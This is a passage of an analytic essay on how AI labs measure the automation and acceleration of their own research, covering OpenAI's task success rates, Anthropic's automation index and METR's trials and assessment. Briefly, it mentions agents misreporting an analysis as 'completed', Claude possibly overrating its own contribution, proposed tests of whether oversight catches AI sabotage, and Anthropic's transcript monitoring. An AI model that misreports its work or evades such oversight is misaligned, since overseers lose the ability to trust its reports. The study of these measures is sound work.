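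Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, and researchers respond by raising the share of hard tasks from 20% to 70%. The overall success rate falls from 50% to 45%, although the agents have improved on both kinds of task. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping results by how long the tasks would take a person removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

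A company can correct for part of the problem by keeping the mix fixed:

adjusted success rate = sum of (March share of each kind of task × October success rate on that kind)

In the example with monitoring and inference code, the adjusted rate correctly stays at 52%. The correction fails if tasks of the same kind become easier or harder. OpenAI could hold the tasks constant by saving a sample from March and giving it to October's agents. That would turn everyday work into a benchmark, and someone would have to judge the results without the researcher who originally needed them.

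People may also have learned to write clearer requests, and engineers may have improved the tools that agents use. Both would raise the success rate without any change in the model. A company can count these gains when measuring how useful its whole system is, but they add error to an evaluator's estimate of how capable a new model is.

The metric also excludes work that researchers do not delegate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed 23% of all their two-to-four-hour tasks.

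### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's resources they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months, as a measure of what the agents were worth to them. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 members of the research organisation responded. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

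A survey like this covers benefits that a success rate misses. An agent that fails to finish a task may still save its user two hours. A researcher can take that into account when answering, without anyone having to define a task or decide whether the agent succeeded.

The answers can be turned into a rough estimate of productivity by assuming that a team's output is proportional to its number of people or its computing power. Giving up 40% of the people would then mean that six people with agents did as much as ten without, so agents would multiply each person's output by 10/6, or about 1.7. Giving up 30% of the computing power would give a multiplier of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. These estimates are rough because output is not actually proportional to either. A team that loses four of its ten people has more computing power for each person who remains, and a team with little computing power to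 spare may have to cancel its largest experiment. The two percentages also cannot be added, because nobody offered to give up both people and computing power.

The main weakness is that the trade was hypothetical, so no one lost a colleague or a graphics processor by giving a high answer. Researchers who have reorganised their work around agents may also be thinking of the disruption of losing them, which would be greater than the benefit the agents brought. The three-month limit makes it easier to give up colleagues, whose absence may do the most damage later. All the respondents also work for a company that develops and sells these agents.

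Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. If the 28 were a random sample, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 82% to almost 100%, which is clear evidence of a preference. The poll doesn't measure how strong the preference is, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one both count as one vote.

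OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of these researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

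These interviews address research taste, which the success rates barely cover. The answers depend on people's memory and how generously they share credit. They would also be hard to count, as the idea that needed a change from Codex shows.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Agents at OpenAI fail on more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which is odd if the best models have time horizons of many hours on METR's benchmark. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

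Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's unadjusted data would give, because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such an adjustment can be large at an 80% success rate. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If one request in ten is impossible for anybody, the model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon drops to 11 minutes.

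Naam says that estimates of time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's 9 minutes, which implies horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. The estimates come from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and not from direct measurements by METR. Among models that METR has tested, a five-point increase on the index corresponds to roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a five-point error would roughly double or halve Naam's ratios.

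According to Naam, the Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon. He describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's but limited to one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses how far AI has automated the company's own AI R&D. Google concluded that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved, and that the process as a whole had not accelerated significantly. This is consistent with a short horizon on real tasks, although a company with much better agents could also see little overall acceleration if computing power limited its research.

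### Do the two kinds of horizon measure the same thing?

METR chooses self-contained tasks with complete instructions, whereas researchers delegate whatever comes up. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, involve other people and have changing goals. Naam regards this difference as his main point, and he is right that it matters, because a forecast of how much research agents will automate should include any failures caused by the messiness of real requests.

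The 80% horizon also depends on the mix of tasks, and it can be low even if agents are reliable at some kinds of work. If a test had equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, an agent that never failed at monitoring would still need to succeed on 60% of the inference-code tasks to reach 80% overall. The single figure of 16 minutes therefore doesn't show which kinds of work researchers can safely hand over.

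METR and OpenAI may also be measuring different people's time. METR's times are for skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's employees on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own staff work, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take an outsider 1.3 to 4.8 hours. Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold, and the 41-fold gap at Google to between 2.3-fold and 8.2-fold. Naam accepts that expertise could account for a factor of up to ten, and the full factor would reduce the gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

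This correction depends on whose speed the classifier's estimate of "the time a human would take" is based on. If the estimate is based on a competent outsider's speed, no correction is needed. The ratio would also be smaller for tasks that need little background knowledge.

The standard of success also differs. A program scores METR's tasks, while at OpenAI the classifier has to label the work successful without the researcher having stepped in. When software maintainers replaced automatic tests as the graders in METR's study of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8. A similar effect could explain much of the gap at OpenAI, though nobody has measured it there.

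Multiplying a factor of about six for stricter judgement by the lowest insider factor, five, gives 30, which is close to Naam's 33. The calculation is only rough, because the two factors come from different tasks and partly overlap, since a newcomer's code is more likely to break a project's conventions. But it shows that METR's results could be accurate for its own tasks even if agents at OpenAI are reliable only on very short ones. Naam's data is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of work a company can delegate without supervision, but weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

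### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would only delay the automation of research. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, agents' performance on real tasks would trail their performance on the benchmark by about 18 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

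A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports him at 80% success, but not clearly at 50%. It uses the geometric mean of each time range as the task length, which is 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and fits METR's curve through the two points.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
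| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In this calculation, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Success rose a great deal on tasks of several hours, but the fit implies little improvement on tasks of a few minutes, so the curve has become flatter.

The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because both lie far below the two bands used to calculate them. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16. The close match with Naam's figure is partly a coincidence, since his includes an upward adjustment that this calculation lacks.

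Changes in what researchers delegate could produce the same flattening. If they began handing over short tasks they had previously considered too awkward for an agent, success on short tasks would stall even as the agents improved. Unclear requests and broken tools would also limit success on tasks of every length, and better models would not remove all of those failures. Google's chart doesn't help decide between these explanations because it covers only one period and so shows no trend.

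## Anthropic's index of how much research AI leads

OpenAI's success rates leave out the work that researchers keep for themselves. To estimate the share of AI R&D that agents do, an evaluator needs a list of all the work, including work that nobody delegates. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate how many jobs AI might change. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that occupation's 15 tasks, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, is broad enough to cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

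Epoch AI wanted a finer list because forecasters tend to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure, such as computing power or METR's time horizon. With a task list, they could see which parts of a researcher's job a rising benchmark score covers.

### Sixty tasks and six levels

Epoch AI compiled more than 60 tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming and sorted them into the six categories that OpenAI later used for its agents' output. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters working and keeping models available to users. The researchers tried to split a task if AI seemed likely to automate two parts of it at very different times. They also used finer divisions for work that needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

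They then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. Anthropic writes these ratings as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table shortens Epoch AI's definitions and adds invented examples, all about monitoring a training run.

| Level | AI's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None, or no benefit | An engineer watches the run alone |
| AL1 | Marginal help that leaves the work as it was | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
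| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the loss, and the engineer checks the plots |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | The engineer asks AI to investigate a sudden rise in the loss, then decides what to do |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy. AI finds a fault and prepares a restart, which the engineer approves |
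| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault and restarts the run without anyone looking |

AL3 and AL4 are hard to tell apart. If an engineer gives one general request and then sends six corrections, a rater could call that close direction (AL3) or supervision (AL4). Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that internal benchmarks might improve them.

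The list also describes how people do research now. Agents may not need to write a memo of key findings if they can share information another way, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

### From work records to a percentage

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and gave figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

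Anthropic starts from a set of R&D tasks and looks for evidence of how its staff carry out each one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence comes from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. The index doesn't require an answer key or a repeat of the work under test conditions, so it can cover projects that no benchmark could reproduce. Claude made most of the ratings.

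A percentage also requires a decision about how much each task counts. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

share at AL4 or above = total weight of tasks rated AL4 or AL5 / total weight of all tasks

An evaluator could weight each task by the hours staff spend on it, the computing power it uses or how important an expert thinks it is. The evaluator could also count all tasks equally.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the R&D was at AL3 or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

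These figures are easy to misread. The 26% of work that Claude leads is included in the roughly 90% on which it collaborates with staff, so work at AL3 alone makes up between 64% and 74%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* could suggest that the two figures are separate, because it says Claude "also" collaborates on about 90% of the work. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the work, which suggests that Claude sets the direction, but at AL4 a person still makes the request and approves the result.

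The finding about full autonomy depends on how strictly Anthropic defines AL5. Mint describes AI at this level as identifying a problem, deciding what work it requires, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it. Epoch AI's definition requires only that AI complete a given task with little or no human involvement. Under this looser definition, some routine monitoring might already qualify.

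### How weights and boundaries move the headline

Suppose a small laboratory has six tasks. The invented figures below weight each task first by staff hours and then by how much senior researchers think it contributes to better models.

| Task | Level | Share of staff hours | Judged importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | AL2 | 8% | 30% |
| Designing experiments | AL3 | 16% | 20% |
| Writing experiment code | AL3, close to AL4 | 30% | 15% |
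| Analysing results | AL3 | 20% | 20% |
| Monitoring training runs | AL4 | 10% | 10% |
| Answering technical questions | AL4 | 16% | 5% |

AI leads 26% of the work (10% + 16%) when the work is weighted by hours, but only 15% when it is weighted by importance. The share at AL3 or above is 92% by hours and 70% by importance. If a more generous rater moves experiment code to AL4, the share that AI leads rises to 56% by hours or 30% by importance, even though the laboratory's way of working has not changed.

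A longer list makes each decision matter less, but the share still depends on how the evaluator divides the work. If AI leads 15 of 60 equally weighted tasks, the share is 25%. Splitting five of those 15 into three tasks each raises it to 25 of 70, or 36%.

The boundary also makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose each task has a continuous automation score and counts as AL4 once it reaches 4. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of 3.0 puts 0.6% of tasks at AL4, and an average of 3.74 puts 26% there. A gain of about three quarters of a level would therefore be enough to produce a rise like Anthropic's. An equal further gain would take the share to 88%, leaving it little room to rise. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's tasks follow such a curve, but the example is a reason not to forecast from the headline figure's growth rate. Publishing the share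 of tasks at every level each month would give forecasters much more information.

### Claude as judge of its own contribution

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Claude might overrate its own part in a project, or it might be misled by the records, for example if an agent reports that it "completed" an analysis that a researcher later had to redo.

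Even unbiased mistakes could inflate the result, because Anthropic has far more work at AL3 than at AL4. Suppose 92% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the rater puts one tenth of the work at each of these two levels into the other. If x is the true share at AL4, the measured share is:

0.9x + 0.1 × (0.92 − x) = 0.26

This gives x = 0.21, so the true share would be 21%.

The February result limits how large a constant error could be. If half of the work was at AL3 in February, a rater who wrongly promoted a tenth of it would have reported at least 5%, but the reported figure was less than 1%. Rater error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, unless Anthropic changed the rater or borderline cases became much more common. Both are possible, since models and working habits changed during those six months.

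Employees could check Claude's ratings directly by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing its answers. High overall agreement would not be enough, because easy cases could hide frequent disagreement about whether work belongs at AL3 or AL4. Employees may also misremember how much help they gave, so their agreement with Claude would not prove the ratings right.

### Work that leaves no record and work that is new

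Slack messages and documents are better evidence for some activities than for others. A request to an agent and the code it returns leave a clear record, but a researcher who decides on the walk home that an experiment isn't worth running may leave none. Owen's interviewees considered planning important although it took little dedicated time, so a list built from written records could miss some of the most valuable human work and make AI's share look too high.

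Automation also changes which work a company does. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless for this reason. For example, a laboratory might have people doing 100 units of work, none of it led by AI. If it then adds 35 units of AI-led work that it would not previously have bothered with, AI leads 35/135, or 26%, of the total without having taken over any work from people.

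The extra work may be valuable, such as experiments that no one had time to run, or it may be nearly worthless. According to a post on the same blog, quoted in another comment at Redwood Research, AI could write 90% of a company's code without doubling its engineers' productivity, because people would use it to generate large amounts of low-value code.

New human work has the opposite effect. If researchers begin to spend hours writing instructions for agents and checking their output, the index has to include those hours. Evaluators will miss this work if they keep the old task list so that results stay comparable, but if they update the list, they can no longer tell how much of a change in the index comes from the new tasks.

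### A share is neither a speed nor a success rate

The same index value is compatible with very different savings. Suppose the weights are the hours that people would have needed without AI, with 26% of the work at AL4, 66% at AL3 and 8% below. If AL4 work now takes people a fifth of the time and nothing else gets faster, the total falls to:

66 + 8 + 26/5 = 79% of the original hours

The laboratory could do about 1.3 times as much work with the same staff. If AI also halves the time for AL3 work, the total time falls to 46% of the original, and the laboratory could do about 2.2 times as much. Even then, a shortage of computing power might prevent the extra work from producing better models any faster.

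The levels also don't measure the quality of the finished work. OpenAI's November success rates exclude tasks in which a researcher had to intervene, while Epoch AI's definition of AL4 expects the supervisor to correct the AI system along the way. A session with several corrections could therefore count as AI-led at Anthropic but not as an unaided success at OpenAI. Comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks can't show which company has better agents.

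### Anthropic's case for a shared measure

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and expects that its measurements would change if companies coordinated to slow AI development. It argues that publishing the index regularly would let governments and the public follow changes that otherwise only the companies can see. It also thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

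It would be useful for several companies to publish such an index, even if their methods differed at first, because readers could still track how each company's index changed over time. Comparing index levels between companies would require the same tasks, weights and rater. A company with excellent automated monitoring and one with excellent automated coding could report the same percentage for different reasons.

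Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them monitor such metrics. They could check evidence that the public cannot, including the private messages behind a rating, but they might not be able to publish it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

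### Fourteen ways to track automation

Six months before Anthropic's index, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argued that no single measure is enough and proposed 14 metrics. Its lead author is Alan Chan, not the Chan of MLE-bench. Some of the metrics track how far automation has gone, and others track its effects on AI progress and human oversight.

| Group | Metrics |
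|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI R&D tests; comparisons between people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend); yearly gains in computing efficiency |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; how often AI-generated work has defects; incidents in which AI tries to subvert R&D |
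| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of computing power; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

The capital share is the percentage of AI R&D spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = spending on computing power / total AI R&D spending

A laboratory that spends $2 billion on computing power, $500 million on staff and nothing else has a capital share of 80%. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing labour. The share can be calculated from existing company accounts, without anyone judging whether an AI system "led" anything. But if the laboratory doubles its computing budget for one very large training run, the share rises to 89% without any change in who does the research.

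Counting only the computing power that agents use for research would remove this problem. If a researcher costs a company $2,400 a day and uses $600 of agent computation, agents account for 20% of the combined $3,000. But this share can fall even when agents do more work. If the price of computation halved and researchers used 50% more of it, the agents' share would drop to 16%. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies divide their computing power, which would help separate training runs from the use of agents.

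They suggest using software to automatically track how many hours researchers spend on each research activity. This would show how automating a task changes the way researchers spend their time. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 5 checking it. With an agent, the researcher spends 4 hours on instructions and 16 on checking. AI may now lead the coding, but the researcher has saved only 5 of the original 25 hours.

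Time records would also help with oversight. If a researcher's checking time falls from 16 hours to 2 while the agent produces as much code as before, the agent may have become reliable or the researcher may have stopped paying attention. The number of defects found later would help show which. The main obstacles are building the software and protecting employees' privacy, since a company could use the same records to judge individual workers.

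### Which value would be too high?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of these metrics at which it would limit its use of AI. Readers can see that AI leads 26% of the work but can't tell whether 40% or 80% would be dangerous. The same objection applies to the 14 proposed metrics.

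A limit on the index would be hard to justify because no one has yet shown how its value relates to the risk of losing control over AI development. A limit would also give a company a reason to choose favourable weights or keep borderline tasks at AL3. Laboratories with the same index value could also differ greatly in how well their staff understand what the agents produce.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work at AL4 without understanding it. Counting interventions does not measure understanding either, since a researcher can keep asking for another attempt based only on whether the last one ran.

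An automatic system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, Raj reports. Business Today puts the rate at one or two per 1,000, which implies that the system processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of these reach human reviewers, or one in every one to two million. That fraction doesn't measure how much humans supervise the agents, because the system looks for dangerous behaviour and researchers also see their own agents' results. But staff clearly can't read most of what the agents write.

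Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without help from AI. The researchers would need to thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. If they failed, work on that contribution and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem.

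An audit gives a company something definite to do after a failure. Someone still has to set the pass mark, and two auditors might disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. A sample can also miss problems. If staff did not understand 5% of a laboratory's contributions, 30 random audits would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. A laboratory could pass every audit even if AI led nearly all of its work. That is reasonable if understanding is what matters, but it means the audits would not limit the pace of AI development.

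Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for the speed of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

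## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

To apply a threshold like this, an evaluator has to measure the speed of research. Uplift is the change in a person's or team's output or speed caused by using AI. Acceleration is the ratio of the present rate of AI progress to an earlier rate. An evaluator can measure either one without defining research skill, but needs to know how fast the work would go without AI. Few people at AI companies still work without it, so the evaluator has to arrange for some people to do so, ask people to imagine doing so, or use the company's own past as the comparison.

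### A randomised trial with experienced developers

METR made the comparison in a 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

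Without random assignment, developers might use AI mainly on easy tasks, which would take less time whether or not AI helped. METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so each developer could work both with and without AI. This largely removes differences in skill from the comparison.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
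| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it, but even after finishing the work, the developers would have estimated 80 minutes. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5.

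METR examined 20 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. The slowdown persisted across its analyses. But people who have worked on a project for five years have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do, as METR's comparison of contractors and employees on its own code suggests. The trial is good evidence about experts working in familiar code with early-2025 tools. Its finding about self-perception may hold true for longer than the 19% figure, because better tools do not necessarily make people better at judging how much time they save.

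### Why a repeat of the trial gave unreliable results

In February 2026, METR published an update on its follow-up study. The data suggested that newer models do speed developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR also concluded that the method had become unreliable. This was because some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, since they did not want to risk having to do them by hand.

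Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour and the other five to 1.8 hours. The total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 10 with it, and the measured saving is only 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because developers withheld the tasks before METR assigned anything. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

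Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three tasks would each take 1.5 hours by hand, a developer who starts them together and finishes all three after 2.5 hours has saved two hours. But a study that times each task from start to finish would find that each took 67% longer. Counting finished tasks per day would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to judge whether the tasks were equally large and equally well done.

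METR has explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but the transcripts don't show how long the work would have taken without it. Researchers have to estimate that time instead of measuring it with a control group.

### From a faster task to a faster project

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the speed of individual tasks, and a project's speed also depends on work that AI has not made faster. Suppose two researchers share machines that can handle one training run at a time. Each experiment needs one day of planning, four days of coding and two days of analysis, plus a three-day run. While one experiment runs, the researchers work on others.

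Without AI, an experiment takes seven days of a researcher's time, so the pair can complete 20/7, or about 2.9, experiments in ten working days. The machines are busy for 8.6 of those days. Now suppose AI makes coding four times as fast. An experiment takes four days of a researcher's time, and the pair could prepare five in ten days. But the machines can complete only 10/3, or about 3.3, runs:

speed-up of the project = 3.3 / 2.9 = 1.17

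Coding is now 4 times as fast and each researcher's own work is 1.75 times as fast, but the project produces only 17% more experiments. Making the agent even faster would not help. The researchers could gain more by using their spare time to choose better experiments, or by having the agent shorten the training runs.

AI can also change which work people attempt. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Measuring the time saved on a fixed list of tasks would miss this benefit. Counting experiments would include it, but would weight useless and valuable experiments equally.

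### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover a person's whole job. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times the speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. METR expected this difference because people can do a task much faster without the result being worth much more.

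In answer to identically worded questions, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another but gave reasons to doubt the size of the increases. Consistency is weak support here because the developers in the 2025 trial expected a speed-up and later reported one, and both answers were wrong in the same direction.

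Researchers can also estimate the speedup from output data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. But his economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line is as useful as a line written before 2025. That is a large assumption, because agents also make low-value code easy to produce. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

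The highest figures come from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October 2026, they reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce equal gains for the company.

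A few high answers can also skew the average. If nine employees answer 5 and one answers 75, the average is 12. People may be thinking of the tasks AI helps with most. An employee who gets a 12-hour analysis in one hour can honestly report a factor of 12, even if nobody would have done the analysis without AI.

Correcting for the error found in the 2025 trial, a factor of 1.5, would only reduce the figure from 12 to 8. But nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people, newer agents and a vaguer question. METR (2026) had already criticised the number of respondents and the coarseness and framing of the questions in a more formal survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

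The question would be clearer if it defined "12 times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one possible definition in its discussion of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. AI gives a company a fourfold serial labour acceleration if the company would be just as well off without AI but with employees who could each do four hours of work, including meetings, reading and thinking, in every hour. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much acceleration. OpenAI's survey about giving up computing power or headcount involves a similar trade, but in resources that a company can count.

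### A capability index and its slope

For a whole company, the outcome that matters most is how fast its models improve. One benchmark cannot measure this for long because models reach its ceiling, but a capability index such as Epoch AI's combines many. A common way to calculate a model's score resembles METR's time-horizon curve, but with a fitted difficulty for each benchmark in place of human working time:

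expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The fitted values are those that best match all the recorded results. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and a model with a capability of 155 should score 82%. The second model should score 38% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160. Models tested on different benchmarks can therefore be placed on one scale, as long as their sets of benchmarks overlap enough.

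The points have no natural meaning, but their growth over time can be compared:

acceleration = recent slope / earlier slope

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR's chart has Anthropic's models gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. METR's estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year:

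29 / 15.3 = 1.9

A developer can improve quickly without accelerating. OpenAI's own capability-index trend is 16.4 points a year. If OpenAI had always improved at that rate, its acceleration would be 1. Anthropic's recent slope looks much steeper than OpenAI's, but the two are comparable only if the indices use the same benchmarks and scale.

Doubling every point on the scale would double both of Anthropic's slopes and leave their ratio at 1.9, but stretching only the upper part, where the newest models score, would change the ratio. If a gain from 150 to 160 takes less real improvement than a gain from 130 to 140, the index will show an acceleration that did not happen. The spacing depends on assumptions about task difficulty that no measurement settles.

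### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

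METR's list of what it could see, quoted by the blog thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, headcount, computing power, amounts of code, spending on agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

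Public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, with little other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had trained three more models between July and October without releasing them, and their scores made a lasting change in that rate more plausible. METR dated each unreleased model to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it.

| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
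| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses also vary the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, so some of their estimates fall below the interval. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone is therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

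METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and draws partly on non-public evidence. Most of the team, but not all, accepted a speedup of about 2 times. They had reason to expect less, because progress has diminishing returns and depends partly on growing computing power. Doubling its overall pace should therefore take a remarkable increase in other inputs, as METR explains in the summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

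METR was confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute had kept growing, but steady growth adds about the same number of points to the index every year. If it contributed 7 of the earlier 15 points, it would still contribute 7 of the recent 29. Training compute could have made the slope steeper only by growing faster, and METR ruled that out.

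### What AI's 80% is a share of

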